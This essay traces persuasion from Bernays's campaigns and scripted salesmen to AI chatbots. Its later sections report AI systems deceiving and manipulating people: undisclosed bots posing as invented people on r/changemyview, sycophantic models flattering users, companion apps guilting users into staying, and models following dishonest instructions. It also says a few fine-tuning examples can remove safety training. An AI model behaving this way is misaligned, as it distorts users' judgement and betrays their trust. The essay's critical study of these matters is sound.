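The doctors had endorsed a large breakfast, not bacon in particular. The letter also encouraged them to agree by stating that the body loses energy overnight. A reply rate of 90 per cent without one dissenter would be extraordinary for any postal survey. Bernays said that bacon sales went up, but gave no figures. In his 1928 book, he had described getting doctors to recommend bacon only as something a modern salesman would do. He may have been protecting a client, but the main evidence for the campaign is therefore his much later recollection.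 Hearty breakfasts with cured meat had also been common in the nineteenth century, as Edible San Luis Obispo notes, so at most he revived a habit that many older Americans would have remembered.

### The "Torches of Freedom" march

George Washington Hill, president of the American Tobacco Company, wanted women to smoke more of its Lucky Strike cigarettes, and saw the taboo on women smoking in the street as an obstacle. Bernays's research was largely a consultation with a psychoanalyst, A. A. Brill, who gave him his symbol by telling him that emancipated women saw cigarettes as "torches of freedom". Bernays chose to hold the event at the Easter parade on Fifth Avenue on 31 March 1929, where there would be crowds and photographers anyway.

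Bernays's secretary, Bertha Hunt, sent telegrams to thirty debutantes inviting them to smoke in the cause of equality, and the feminist Ruth Hale issued a similar call. Between six and twelve women marched. Newspapers described the march as a protest against a sexual taboo, and the public had no way of knowing that the protest's spokeswoman worked for a publicist whose client sold cigarettes. Popular accounts often say that Bernays paid the marchers, but clear evidence of payment exists for only one, Nancy Hardin.

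Murphree explains in *Teaching the Article* that her verdict on the march rests on more than 250 newspaper articles, many of them in Bernays's own scrapbooks at the Library of Congress. Historians who called it a triumph had generally relied on Bernays alone. News agencies sent the story and a photograph of Hardin and her husband nationwide, but many papers gave it only a few lines among the day's oddities. The New York World's headline was "Paraders Ignore 10 Girl Smokers", and several papers were more interested in whether women would follow Paris fashion and cover their knees. By mid-April some were printing that the smokers had been "planted". The scrapbooks are incomplete, as Bernays noted, but a publicist is unlikely to have left the most flattering cuttings out of his own collection.

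The taboo against women smoking in public was already weakening. Theatres in Chicago and New York had opened smoking rooms for women by 1920, and in 1927 the New York Times reported that a woman "can smoke anywhere". The sociologist Michael Schudson pointed out in *Advertising, the Uneasy Persuasion* (1984) that women had smoked in public for years before the march, and had made the front pages without Bernays's help. He thought advertising had followed this trend, and that Bernays's claim to have greatly increased women's smoking could not be taken at face value.

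Sales figures support Schudson. By the usual estimates, women accounted for 5 per cent of American cigarette purchases in 1923, 12 per cent in 1929 and 18.1 per cent in 1935. Their share rose by 7 points in the six years before the march and by about 6 points in the six years after it, so the figures show no turning point in 1929. They can't rule out a small effect, since nobody knows what the share would have been without the march, and two weeks after it the Boston Globe reported that smoking in the street was becoming a fad among fashionable women in Boston.

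### Green for Lucky Strike

In 1934, women were said to avoid Lucky Strikes because the green packet clashed with their clothes. Hill refused to change the packet because he had spent a fortune advertising it, so Bernays set out to make green fashionable.

This time the group leaders were people who decided what others wore and how they decorated their homes. Bernays wrote to fashion designers, interior decorators, department stores and prominent women about green as the colour of the coming season. He also arranged gallery exhibitions and window displays in green, and a society ball, in aid of a hospital, where guests wore green. The charity and the hostesses were real, but American Tobacco paid for the campaign and kept its role hidden. The public saw a fashion that seemed to have caught on in several places at once.

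Green does seem to have been popular that season, but some colour is popular every season, and Bernays is again the main source on what caused it. There is even less evidence that the campaign sold more Lucky Strikes to women, which was the result Hill was paying for. For that to happen, green clothes had to become common, women had to stop minding the green packet, and they then had to choose Lucky Strikes over other brands. No comparison separates the campaign's effect on sales from that of the company's ordinary advertising. In 1942 the company changed the packet to white.

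### United Fruit and Guatemala

The United Fruit Company, an American banana grower, was the largest landowner in Guatemala, and Bernays had worked for it since the 1940s. In 1952 the country's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, began a land reform that took uncultivated land from large estates. The government offered to pay owners the value they had declared for tax, which United Fruit considered far too little.

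Few Americans were likely to care about a dispute over banana land, so Bernays chose the theme of a communist foothold close to the United States. The group leaders he targeted were newspaper publishers and editors. Beginning in 1952, he took parties of them on tours of the region at the company's expense. Thomas McCann, who worked in the company's publicity department, later wrote that the company carefully staged what the visitors saw and heard. American readers got alarming reports from journalists who seemed independent, usually without learning how much the company had done to arrange the reports.

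The tours, the hostile coverage and the coup are all well documented. President Eisenhower approved a secret operation in 1953, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) armed a small force of exiles and set up a radio station that exaggerated the force's strength. Árbenz resigned on 27 June 1954, after his army proved unwilling to fight.

Historians disagree about how much the company's publicity contributed. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer gave the company and its lobbying a large role. Richard Immerman's *The CIA in Guatemala*, from the same year, put more weight on American officials' existing Cold War outlook. Piero Gleijeses went further in *Shattered Hope* (1991). He interviewed Árbenz's widow and the Guatemalan communist leader José Manuel Fortuny, and concluded that Washington acted out of fear of communism and was right that Árbenz was close to the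 communists. Fortuny told him that the Americans would have overthrown them even if Guatemala had grown no bananas.

Gleijeses has the stronger case on motive. Within days of Árbenz's fall, the American government brought an antitrust suit against United Fruit, which is hard to explain if the company was directing policy. Publicity could still have mattered in a smaller way. A secret operation doesn't need public demand, but it is much safer for a government if editors and members of Congress are unlikely to object. Bernays probably made objections less likely, though nobody has measured by how much.

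### Invented people on r/changemyview

Bernays needed real doctors and debutantes, any of whom could have refused or revealed the arrangement. A language model can write as a doctor or debutante who doesn't exist. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried something close to this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider or modify their view, even partly. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the researchers didn't ask for permission.

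They described the design in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software picked out new posts that the models could answer without knowing recent news, and assigned each at random to one of three treatments:

- In the generic treatment, language models saw only the post.
- For personalisation, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models then used these guesses in writing the reply.
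- The community-aligned treatment used a model that the researchers had trained further on past comments that won deltas.

Each time, the software generated sixteen replies, and a model compared them in pairs until one was left. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and an account posted the chosen reply after a delay of 10 minutes to 3 hours so that it wouldn't seem suspiciously fast.

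The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers dropped those that were later deleted, leaving 478. Personalised comments earned a delta 18.0 per cent of the time, generic ones 16.8 per cent and community-aligned ones 9.0 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for comments by people. The gap between personalised and generic comments is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that profiling the posters helped.

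The accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' announcement, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. About 43 per cent contained a first-person claim to some identity, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, but only 4 per cent claimed formal credentials. The comments borrowed the authority of eyewitnesses much more often than that of experts, perhaps because an anonymous user can't easily prove that they are a doctor, while readers don't usually expect proof of personal experience.

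The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported. The ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the moderators complained that the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The commission had also advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, but its advice wasn't binding. The team falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action,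 and the team decided not to publish. The commission defended the project, saying it produced important insights at minimal risk.

The experiment can't show whether invented identities persuade people, because none of the three treatments varied them. The released comments can't show this either, because nothing in them indicates which treatment each came from.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The researchers randomised posts among the AI treatments but not between AI and human commenters. Each AI comment was the best of sixteen attempts, while the human figure includes hasty replies. A fairer comparison is with regular users who had posted at least thirty comments in a year. The personalised and generic treatments still ranked above about 98 per cent of them.

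Dropping more than half the posts could have inflated the result if people who had just awarded a delta were less likely to delete their posts, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. Assuming the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. Even if none of the 583 discarded posts had produced one, the rate would be about 6.6 per cent, more than twice the human figure.

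Alpert and Adams (2025) suggest in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* that some posters may have been bots, in which case AI was persuading AI. But bots could have awarded deltas to people as well, so they would explain the gap only if they favoured comments written by AI. A bigger problem is that a delta records a public concession by someone who had asked for counterarguments, and the researchers didn't ask anyone weeks later what they believed. An 18 per cent delta rate is therefore not an 18-point shift in attitudes, and it is weak evidence about people who never asked to have their minds changed.

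The researchers also wrote that no user had said they suspected AI was writing the comments. Reddit's own systems detected more than its users did. Alpert and Adams report that the company had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though the exact order of events is unclear.

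## Scripts and trained charm: speakers, sales staff and chatbots

Bernays could choose which doctors and debutantes to approach, but he couldn't control everything they said. An organisation with thousands of its own speakers or sales staff can come much closer by giving them a script and training them to make the words sound like their own. If both work, it hardly matters whether the speaker believes in the cause or only needs the wages.

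### The Four Minute Men

In April 1917 Donald Ryerson, a young man from Chicago, proposed to George Creel that volunteers give short patriotic speeches during cinema intervals. He had already tried the idea in his home city. Creel agreed within ten minutes, and the Four Minute Men became a division of the Committee on Public Information. Cinemas introduced each speaker with a standard slide and gave the organisation the exclusive right to address their audiences.

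Washington chose the topics, which ranged from the draft to income tax, and sent out bulletins with arguments and sample speeches. Speakers wrote their own talks from this material. The Committee on Public Information (1920) wrote in its final report that it wanted individual expression but did not want Washington's message to be "lost in transmission through the speaker".

History Matters, an American history website, reprints the advice in the first bulletin. At 130 to 150 words a minute, a speaker could say 520 to 600 words in four minutes. The bulletin suggested timing each part, with perhaps 15 seconds for the opening, 45 to describe the war bond and 15 for the final appeal. It warned speakers not to let applause pull them off their outline, and told them to drop worn-out phrases such as "Doing your bit" and send in any better slogans they came across. Some bulletins also specified the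 audience. *Mobilising Manpower, Minds, and Money* (Khan, 2025) quotes one from August 1918 that told speakers to address men between 32 and 45 instead of "the boys", because older men would weigh the evidence before they decided.

The speaker was familiar to the audience and often spoke its language. In New York, Yiddish speakers visited thirty theatres twice a week and reached about 25,000 people. Thomas Rouillaurd, a Sioux, spoke mainly to other Native Americans around Dupree, South Dakota. This was the "key men" method with a time limit and a text added.

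The text could be dishonest even when the speaker was sincere. A sample speech for the second war loan began with the speaker announcing that he had just learned of a German spy "among us", who was reporting to Berlin on how well the loan was selling. He and thousands of other speakers had received this news in a bulletin.

Headquarters dropped speakers who bored their audiences, brought in party politics or lost their self-control. When a Pennsylvania newspaper reported that a Four Minute Man had threatened pro-Germans with tar, feathers and a rope, officials in Washington investigated and found that he didn't belong to the organisation. Few speakers objected on grounds of conscience, but few were likely to, since opponents of the war had no reason to volunteer and the government was prosecuting people who spoke against it.

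The committee credited 75,000 speakers with 755,190 speeches to a total audience of 314,454,514. Both totals are partly guesswork. Local branches had reported 505,190 speeches, and headquarters added 70,000 for the early campaigns and 180,000 for the last six. It also added 112 million to a reported audience of 202 million. The audience total is about three times the population of the United States because it counts attendances, and a regular filmgoer may have heard dozens of speeches. Many accounts, including the introduction on History Matters, give more than 7.5 million speeches. Creel himself printed that figure, which is ten times too high, nine pages before he gave the correct one. On the lower figure, each speaker averaged about ten speeches in eighteen months, to some 400 people at a time.

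### The cash register script

A salesman on commission is a better test of the script than a patriotic volunteer. In the 1880s few shopkeepers thought they needed a cash register, and their clerks resented the machine because they felt accused of theft. John Patterson, who ran the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, recruited his brother-in-law Joseph Crane to sell it. On his first trip Crane demonstrated the machine to sixteen merchants and got no orders. After each one left, he wrote down the points he had forgotten to make, and the next day he sold registers to three of the sixteen. Within three months he was telling every customer the same thing in almost the same words. Patterson had a stenographer take down the pitch, and in 1887 he sent it to all his agents. It became known as the Primer.

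Patterson's sales script was early but not the first. Friedman (1998), in *John H. Patterson and the Sales Strategy of the National Cash Register Company*, points out that the Equitable Life Assurance Society published *Hints for Agents* in 1859. In 1879 Bates Harrington published an exposé of the scripts used by sellers of books, atlases and lightning rods, so some customers could have known the tricks before Patterson's agents learned them.

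The Primer divided a sale into four steps:

1. In the approach, the salesman didn't mention the cash register. He offered to help the merchant increase his profits.
2. In the proposition, he described the machine, but tried only to get the merchant to a demonstration in a hotel room or branch office, away from the interruptions of the shop.
3. In the demonstration, he recited the text and pointed to parts of the machine wherever it had an asterisk.
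4. At the close, he took the order for granted. He asked what colour the merchant would like, filled in the form and handed over a pen.

The merchant was supposed to feel that he was buying on his own good judgement. Forty years later, Bernays wanted piano buyers to feel the same way, though he hoped to achieve this without a salesman.

Objections were harder to script. The company first collected answers in a Book of Arguments, then combined it with the Primer in a manual that grew to nearly 200 pages by 1904. Salesmen couldn't master that much material, and by 1910 the company had cut the manual to 56 pages. When a salesman had no prepared answer to an objection, Crane recommended replying that the objection was exactly why the merchant should have a register. The merchant would usually ask why, which gave the salesman a few seconds to think of an answer.

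The company also wanted sincerity, and treated it as a skill. After the agent John Watson gave a demonstration at the 1895 sales convention, a colleague praised him because his manner suggested "he thought he was telling the truth". A. T. Webb, the agent in Portland, Oregon, liked to tell customers that he wouldn't sell them a register they had no use for. He also wrote that if a man wanted a register like his neighbour's, he sold him that one first, even if it didn't entirely suit the business, and taught him about the others after getting the order in writing.

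Many agents ignored the Primer. In 1893 Patterson visited fifty towns in fifty-one days and played a shopkeeper while his agents tried to sell to him. One in Newark told him that selling was all personality and that he was no parrot, then went through the whole demonstration without using any money. Patterson asked him where the money went. An agent in Brooklyn knew every word of the script but shouted it, so Patterson sent him back to the factory to learn how to say it. He dismissed agents who refused to memorise the text. According to company lore, those who learned it at least doubled their sales, but they may also have been the more diligent salesmen.

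### Charm as part of the job

Almost a century later, the sociologist Robin Leidner, in *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), described how she trained to sell life insurance at a large midwestern firm. Instructors coached her on exactly what to say, how to stand and when to make eye contact. Trainees learned set jokes and arguments. They chanted "I feel happy! I feel terrific!" to build up what the firm called a Positive Mental Attitude, which was meant to help them keep knocking on doors after a string of refusals.

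Many of the insurance agents Leidner studied valued the script. It helped them control the conversation and get past customers' objections, and they earned more when it worked. The script gave the agents power over customers, whereas the routine at McDonald's, which she also studied, mostly let the company control the workers. The agents therefore had a reason to follow the script even if they didn't believe every word, although that reason probably made believing easier.

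In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used "emotional labour" to mean managing one's feelings to produce the display an employer pays for. At Delta Air Lines, she watched trainers teach flight attendants to treat the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as guests. When a passenger was rude, attendants were supposed to imagine a reason, such as fear of flying. Hochschild distinguished "surface acting", in which a worker puts on a smile, from "deep acting", in which the worker tries to feel what the smile expresses. Deep acting is more convincing, but a script alone can't produce it.

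Flight attendants also found the required friendliness tiring. In one story Hochschild heard, a businessman asked an attendant why she wasn't smiling. She asked him to smile first, and when he did, told him to hold it for fifteen hours. Some attendants found it hard to stop acting friendly after work, while others felt like fakes. When airlines gave them more passengers and less time in the 1970s, some kept to the rules but smiled less.

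In *White Collar* (1951), C. Wright Mills had worried about customers as well as staff. He described a "personality market" in which employers buy a worker's friendliness along with the worker's time. He thought this market needed large organisations that select and train their staff, jobs that consist of meeting the public in the firm's name, and customers who are mostly strangers. Villagers would soon have noticed if a shopkeeper was friendly only to make sales, but a saleswoman in a department store might never see a customer again. Mills argued that people would eventually learn that the friendliness was for sale and start to distrust friendliness in general. His book is social criticism and doesn't measure this distrust, but it suggests why charm could lose its power through overuse even if each salesperson still performed it well.

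### How scripted work wears out

By about 2003 scripts were common in American restaurants, shops and call centres, according to Dollars & Sense's *Scripted Talk*. Starbucks gave staff a list of questions for making small talk. Waiters at one Italian restaurant chain had to suggest five things with every dinner order, and had to offer a specific drink, such as a glass of chianti, rather than ask whether the customer wanted a drink.

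Many workers found this manipulative or embarrassing, so employers watched them. The restaurant chain sent someone posing as a customer every two weeks, and a waiter who got a bad report could expect worse shifts. In a 2002 survey of 735 North American call centres, 93 per cent monitored calls. Workers who refused on grounds of conscience seem mostly to have done so quietly, by skipping lines when they thought nobody was listening or by leaving. Annual staff turnover was around 125 per cent in chain restaurants and 35 to 50 per cent in call centres, though low pay and tiring shifts must explain a good part of that.

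Scripts never fixed speech completely. Hultgren (2008) studied call centres in Britain and Denmark and found that rules about language significantly influenced what staff said, but Chan and Chandra Sagaran (2019) recorded servers at a fast-food counter and found a good deal of variation in supposedly uniform exchanges. More uniformity might not have increased sales, either, since a script may stop a good salesman from noticing that a customer is bored. The economist Rosemary Batt compared teams within one company and found that those who managed their own work sold more than those under close control.

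### Instructions and post-training

A chatbot follows written instructions as a salesperson follows a script. Post-training, like a training school, gives it a general manner that persists across conversations on any subject.

Unlike a sales script, a language model can respond to objections that nobody anticipated. In every conversation, it can use the whole 200-page manual that was too long for Patterson's salesmen, and it doesn't need a chant to prepare for the next call. It can still be wrong or drift from its instructions in a long conversation, but it doesn't skip lines out of embarrassment or because no manager is present.

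Chatbots can learn charm without a script, because the people who judge answers during post-training tend to prefer those that agree with them. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, found it in all five chatbots they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In the human ratings they analysed, matching the user's existing views was one of the best predictors that people would prefer an answer.

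In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model too flattering. Within days, users were posting examples of it praising terrible business plans and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. OpenAI said it had started to reward the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Users in a trial had liked the new version. A few expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

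This was feedback working much as a marketing organisation would want, since it found out what customers liked and gave them more of it.

### What flattery does to people

OpenAI's update was an extreme case, but milder flattery is common. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven leading models for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Even when readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that a post's writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

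They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the second, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to flatter them or not. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The effects were larger when participants only imagined a quarrel, so the experiment with real quarrels is the better guide.

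*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in politics, based on three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased. Its one-sided choice of facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while its validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

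In these experiments, flattery pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. An advertiser or a government usually wants to move people towards a goal of its own. Flattery could help with that if the trust it earns carries over to a later recommendation. An article that Stuff carried gives the hypothetical example of an exhausted, indebted nurse who asks her employer's chatbot whether to take extra shifts at a reduced rate. If she had confided in the chatbot for months, it could probably influence her decision, and she couldn't easily tell whether it was serving her or the hospital. But there is little direct evidence on how much trust carries over in this way. In political debates with strangers, the amount of information a chatbot supplies explains more of its advantage than charm does.

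### Whether people follow a warmer chatbot

A good doctor can be kind without agreeing with everything a patient says, but warmth and flattery seem hard to separate in language models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, at the University of Oxford, trained five models to give warmer answers and compared them with the originals in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). On questions about general knowledge, medicine and false claims, the warm versions had error rates about 7 percentage points higher on average. The gap widened when the user mentioned feeling sad or stated a mistaken belief. Training the models to be colder did not raise error rates comparably, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the additional errors.

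People don't always trust a friendlier chatbot more. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang assigned 224 people to chatbots that had either a friendly or a neutral tone, and that either did or didn't change their position to agree with the user. Agreement raised trust in the neutral chatbots, because it seemed genuine, but lowered trust in the friendly ones. Customers may well react the same way to a salesman who smiles broadly and has no opinions of his own.

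The appeal of warmth also fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues reported trials with 3,532 people, some of whom talked to chatbots that sought a personal relationship to varying degrees. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first, but less so over four weeks. Their attachment still grew, as did their intention to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and a month of use brought no measurable benefit to participants' mental or social wellbeing.

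Some users have also demanded charm from reluctant companies. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that the new model was cold, and the company restored the old one for paying customers within days.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, depend on users' attachment for their income. A goodbye signals that the app is about to lose the user's attention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six of the most downloaded apps responded to 1,200 farewells. In about 37 per cent of cases, the reply used one of six tactics to keep the user there. Some replies tried to make users feel guilty by complaining that they were leaving already. Others played on the fear of missing out by hinting at something the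 user would want to see before going. A few ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. One app, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so companion apps can be built without them.

The researchers then tried the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled conversations. The most effective one produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as an ordinary farewell did, though that baseline was small because most people who say goodbye then leave. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment, and some stayed only to object. Tactics that used guilt or possessiveness made people more likely to say they would give up the app and warn others about it.

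A pushy salesman faces a similar choice between this sale and the next one. The study couldn't establish whether developers had written the tactics into the chatbots' instructions or whether the tactics had emerged from training on conversations that lasted longer. The user's experience is the same either way, but in the second case there may be no employee who decided to make people feel guilty and could have refused to do it.

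### Cost, copies and consistency

The Four Minute Men cost the government $101,555. Speakers and donors also paid travel and office costs, though most of those figures are estimates. Together, these costs come to about $3.50 a speech, or just under one cent per listener, which is perhaps 18 cents in today's money. By comparison, a chatbot conversation with ten replies of 250 words each would cost about 12 cents if the operator pays $3 for every million tokens (pieces of words) the model reads and $15 for every million it writes. That includes the cost of rereading earlier messages before each reply.

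A chatbot is much cheaper per listener than a salesman, whose ten-minute phone call costs over $3 in wages at $20 an hour, but not much cheaper than a volunteer speaking in a full cinema. The big change is that the cost of an individual conversation has fallen to roughly the cost per listener of a speech.

The committee needed eighteen months to enlist 75,000 speakers, whereas an operator with enough computing power can start that many copies of a model almost at once. The copies don't all use the same words, but they share the same training, so a flaw in it can affect them all. A bad bulletin had to pass through thousands of speakers, some of whom would have left out the German spy, but OpenAI's flattering update changed the manner of every copy within days.

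### Whether trained refusal can replace conscience

Developers train most commercial chatbots to refuse some requests, which has advantages over relying on employees to do so. A chatbot doesn't need wages and can't lose its job for refusing. Testers can also try thousands of requests before release and see which ones it refuses. Human conscience is often a weak safeguard. The insurance agents Leidner studied mostly came to like their script. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 men obeyed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level.

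The opposing case has better evidence. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), compared how people and language models responded to the same instructions to cheat on someone else's behalf. In a task where they reported dice rolls for money, people carried out fully dishonest instructions 42 per cent of the time and models 93 per cent. In a tax-reporting task the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating worked better than general reminders to be ethical. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

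Refusals are also fairly easy to remove. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a customer could undo much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI can monitor customers who do this through its service, but someone who has downloaded a model and runs it on their own computers is much harder to stop.

Another difficulty is that individual persuasive messages are usually harmless. A request for a friendly reply to a worried customer gives a model no reason to refuse, even if the product is worthless. An employee who has been at the company for a year may know about the complaints and unpaid refunds. Models could be given this information and told to act on it, but the company selling the product would have to provide it.

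Trained refusals can stop a customer from using a chatbot for some obviously harmful campaigns, but they are a poor check on the company that trains the model, because the company decides what the model refuses. The people who could still object are the engineers, managers and reviewers who build and run it. There are far fewer of them than there were Four Minute Men, and most never see the chatbot's conversations.

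## Audience research and message testing: from coupons to machine learning

Before anyone can write a sales script, somebody has to find out what works on customers. Joseph Crane did this by demonstrating cash registers all day and writing down what he had forgotten to mention. To learn the same thing, a large organisation needs information about its audience before the campaign starts, including what people worry about and whom they trust. It also needs results from the campaign itself, in the form of replies, sales or clicks. Bernays put most of his effort into research beforehand and learned little from results, while the mail-order advertisers of his day based their whole method on results.

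### Polls and market segments

Bernays recommended polls, but good ones became available only in the mid-1930s. In 1936 the magazine Literary Digest posted about ten million ballot cards, got more than two million back and predicted that President Roosevelt would lose. It had taken many of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, which left out poorer voters, and Roosevelt's opponents were also more likely to reply. George Gallup tried to make his sample of around 50,000 resemble the electorate, and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win. Gallup measured opinion for newspapers and also for advertisers, as head of research at the advertising agency Young & Rubicam.

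A poll describes a whole population, but an advertiser usually wants to know which part of it might buy. In 1956 Wendell Smith, an American marketing writer, popularised the term "market segmentation" for designing products and messages to suit distinct groups. Age, income and neighbourhood were the easiest ways to divide people because the census already recorded them, but they are crude measures, since two neighbours of the same age and income may want different cars.

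### Ernest Dichter and the reasons people don't give

Ernest Dichter, a psychologist from Vienna who moved to New York in 1938, thought customers often didn't know why they bought things. In what he called depth interviews, he let people talk at length about bathing or driving and listened for associations they wouldn't have written on a questionnaire. After about a hundred conversations for Ivory soap, he concluded that people saw a bath as a small ritual, especially before a date, and the advertisements began to promise a fresh start. He reported to Chrysler that men associated convertibles with a mistress and saloons with a wife. He advised dealers to put convertibles in the window to draw in men who would then buy a saloon.

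Interviews like these can supply ideas, but they can't show how common a motive is or whether it causes anyone to buy. Two analysts could easily hear different motives in the same conversation. It is also doubtful that Dichter rescued cake mixes, as the best-known story about him goes, by having housewives add a fresh egg so that they felt less guilty about the short cut. In 1935, a Pittsburgh company, P. Duff and Sons, had already patented a mix that needed fresh eggs, on the grounds that housewives preferred them.

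Vance Packard presented motivational research as a threat in *The Hidden Persuaders*. He argued that advertisers and politicians were exploiting motives people weren't aware of, and that they had no right to invade the privacy of people's minds. His privacy objection didn't depend on whether the techniques worked, but his alarm about their power did, and much of his evidence for that power came from researchers who were selling their services. In 1958 the psychologist Raymond Bauer argued in the Harvard Business Review that Packard had greatly exaggerated what the techniques could do. The book also made Dichter more famous.

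### Psychographic profiles and Cambridge Analytica

Psychographics sorts people by values, personality and way of life, combining Dichter's interest in motives with quantitative survey data. In 1978 the research institute SRI introduced a widely used system that sorted Americans into nine types, including "belongers" and "achievers", based on questionnaires. But advertisers couldn't tell which type a stranger belonged to unless that person filled in a questionnaire.

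Social media offered a way round this. In 2015 the psychologists Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used people's Facebook likes to predict their personality scores. The predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, against 0.49 for their friends' judgements. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31 per cent of the variation between people, which is far from the 99.9 per cent precision that Stross repeated about Cambridge Analytica.

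Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target political advertisements during the 2016 American presidential election, according to *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024). But in 2017 the company's executives conceded to the New York Times that they had not used psychographics in Donald Trump's campaign. Britain's Information Commissioner examined the firm's records and reported in 2020 that the firm had relied mainly on commonly available tools, and that some of its staff were worried by their leaders' claims. The firm did misuse personal data, but nobody has shown that its psychographic profiles changed votes.

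Targeting is useful only if different people respond differently to the same message. If one argument works best on nearly everyone, a persuader gains little by knowing who is listening. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which political messages moved most groups in broadly similar ways, but they also cite newer work that found an advantage for targeting on some issues.

The best-known evidence for psychographics comes from Facebook advertisements that Sandra Matz and colleagues showed to more than 3.5 million people in 2017. Advertisements that matched people's personality got up to 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than those that didn't. But Facebook's software chose which members of each group saw which advertisement, favouring those predicted to respond. Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the groups were therefore not properly random,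 so some of the difference may reflect who saw the advertisements.

### What people tell a chatbot

Dichter had to pay interviewers to get people talking about their worries, whereas chatbot users write about theirs unprompted. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), 239 of 240 conversations about mental health revealed at least one of six sensitive attributes, and 108 revealed all six. People in greater distress were no more exposed than others. Language models can also estimate personality from ordinary chats (*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 2026).

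Some companies already use this material for advertising. On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025) reported that people who used the AI could not opt out. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reported that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. This could include a friend's description of a user's divorce, even if that user has never used the AI.

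People may also disclose more to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Some got a chatbot that remembered previous days, some got one with a profile from a long questionnaire, and the rest got one that knew nothing about them. The number of disclosures rose each day in all three groups, and it rose fastest with the chatbot that remembered. When asked how much they had disclosed, people who used that chatbot gave much the same answers as the others, so they may not have noticed the difference. The effect was small, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

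### Whether personalisation adds anything

Personalisation means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient. To measure its effect, researchers have to give the same persuader profiles of some listeners but not others. Comparing a personalised chatbot with a human debater doesn't isolate this effect, because the chatbot might have been more persuasive even without the profile.

Hackenburg and Margetts made the right comparison, testing tailored messages from GPT-4 against the best generic one. The model wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues, using up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party. The tailored messages shifted attitudes by 4.83 points on average and the best generic message shifted them by 6.20, but chance could explain the difference. Using more facts about the reader didn't make the messages more persuasive. Messages that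 GPT-4 had deliberately tailored to the wrong reader shifted attitudes by only 3.12 points, about half as much as the generic one.

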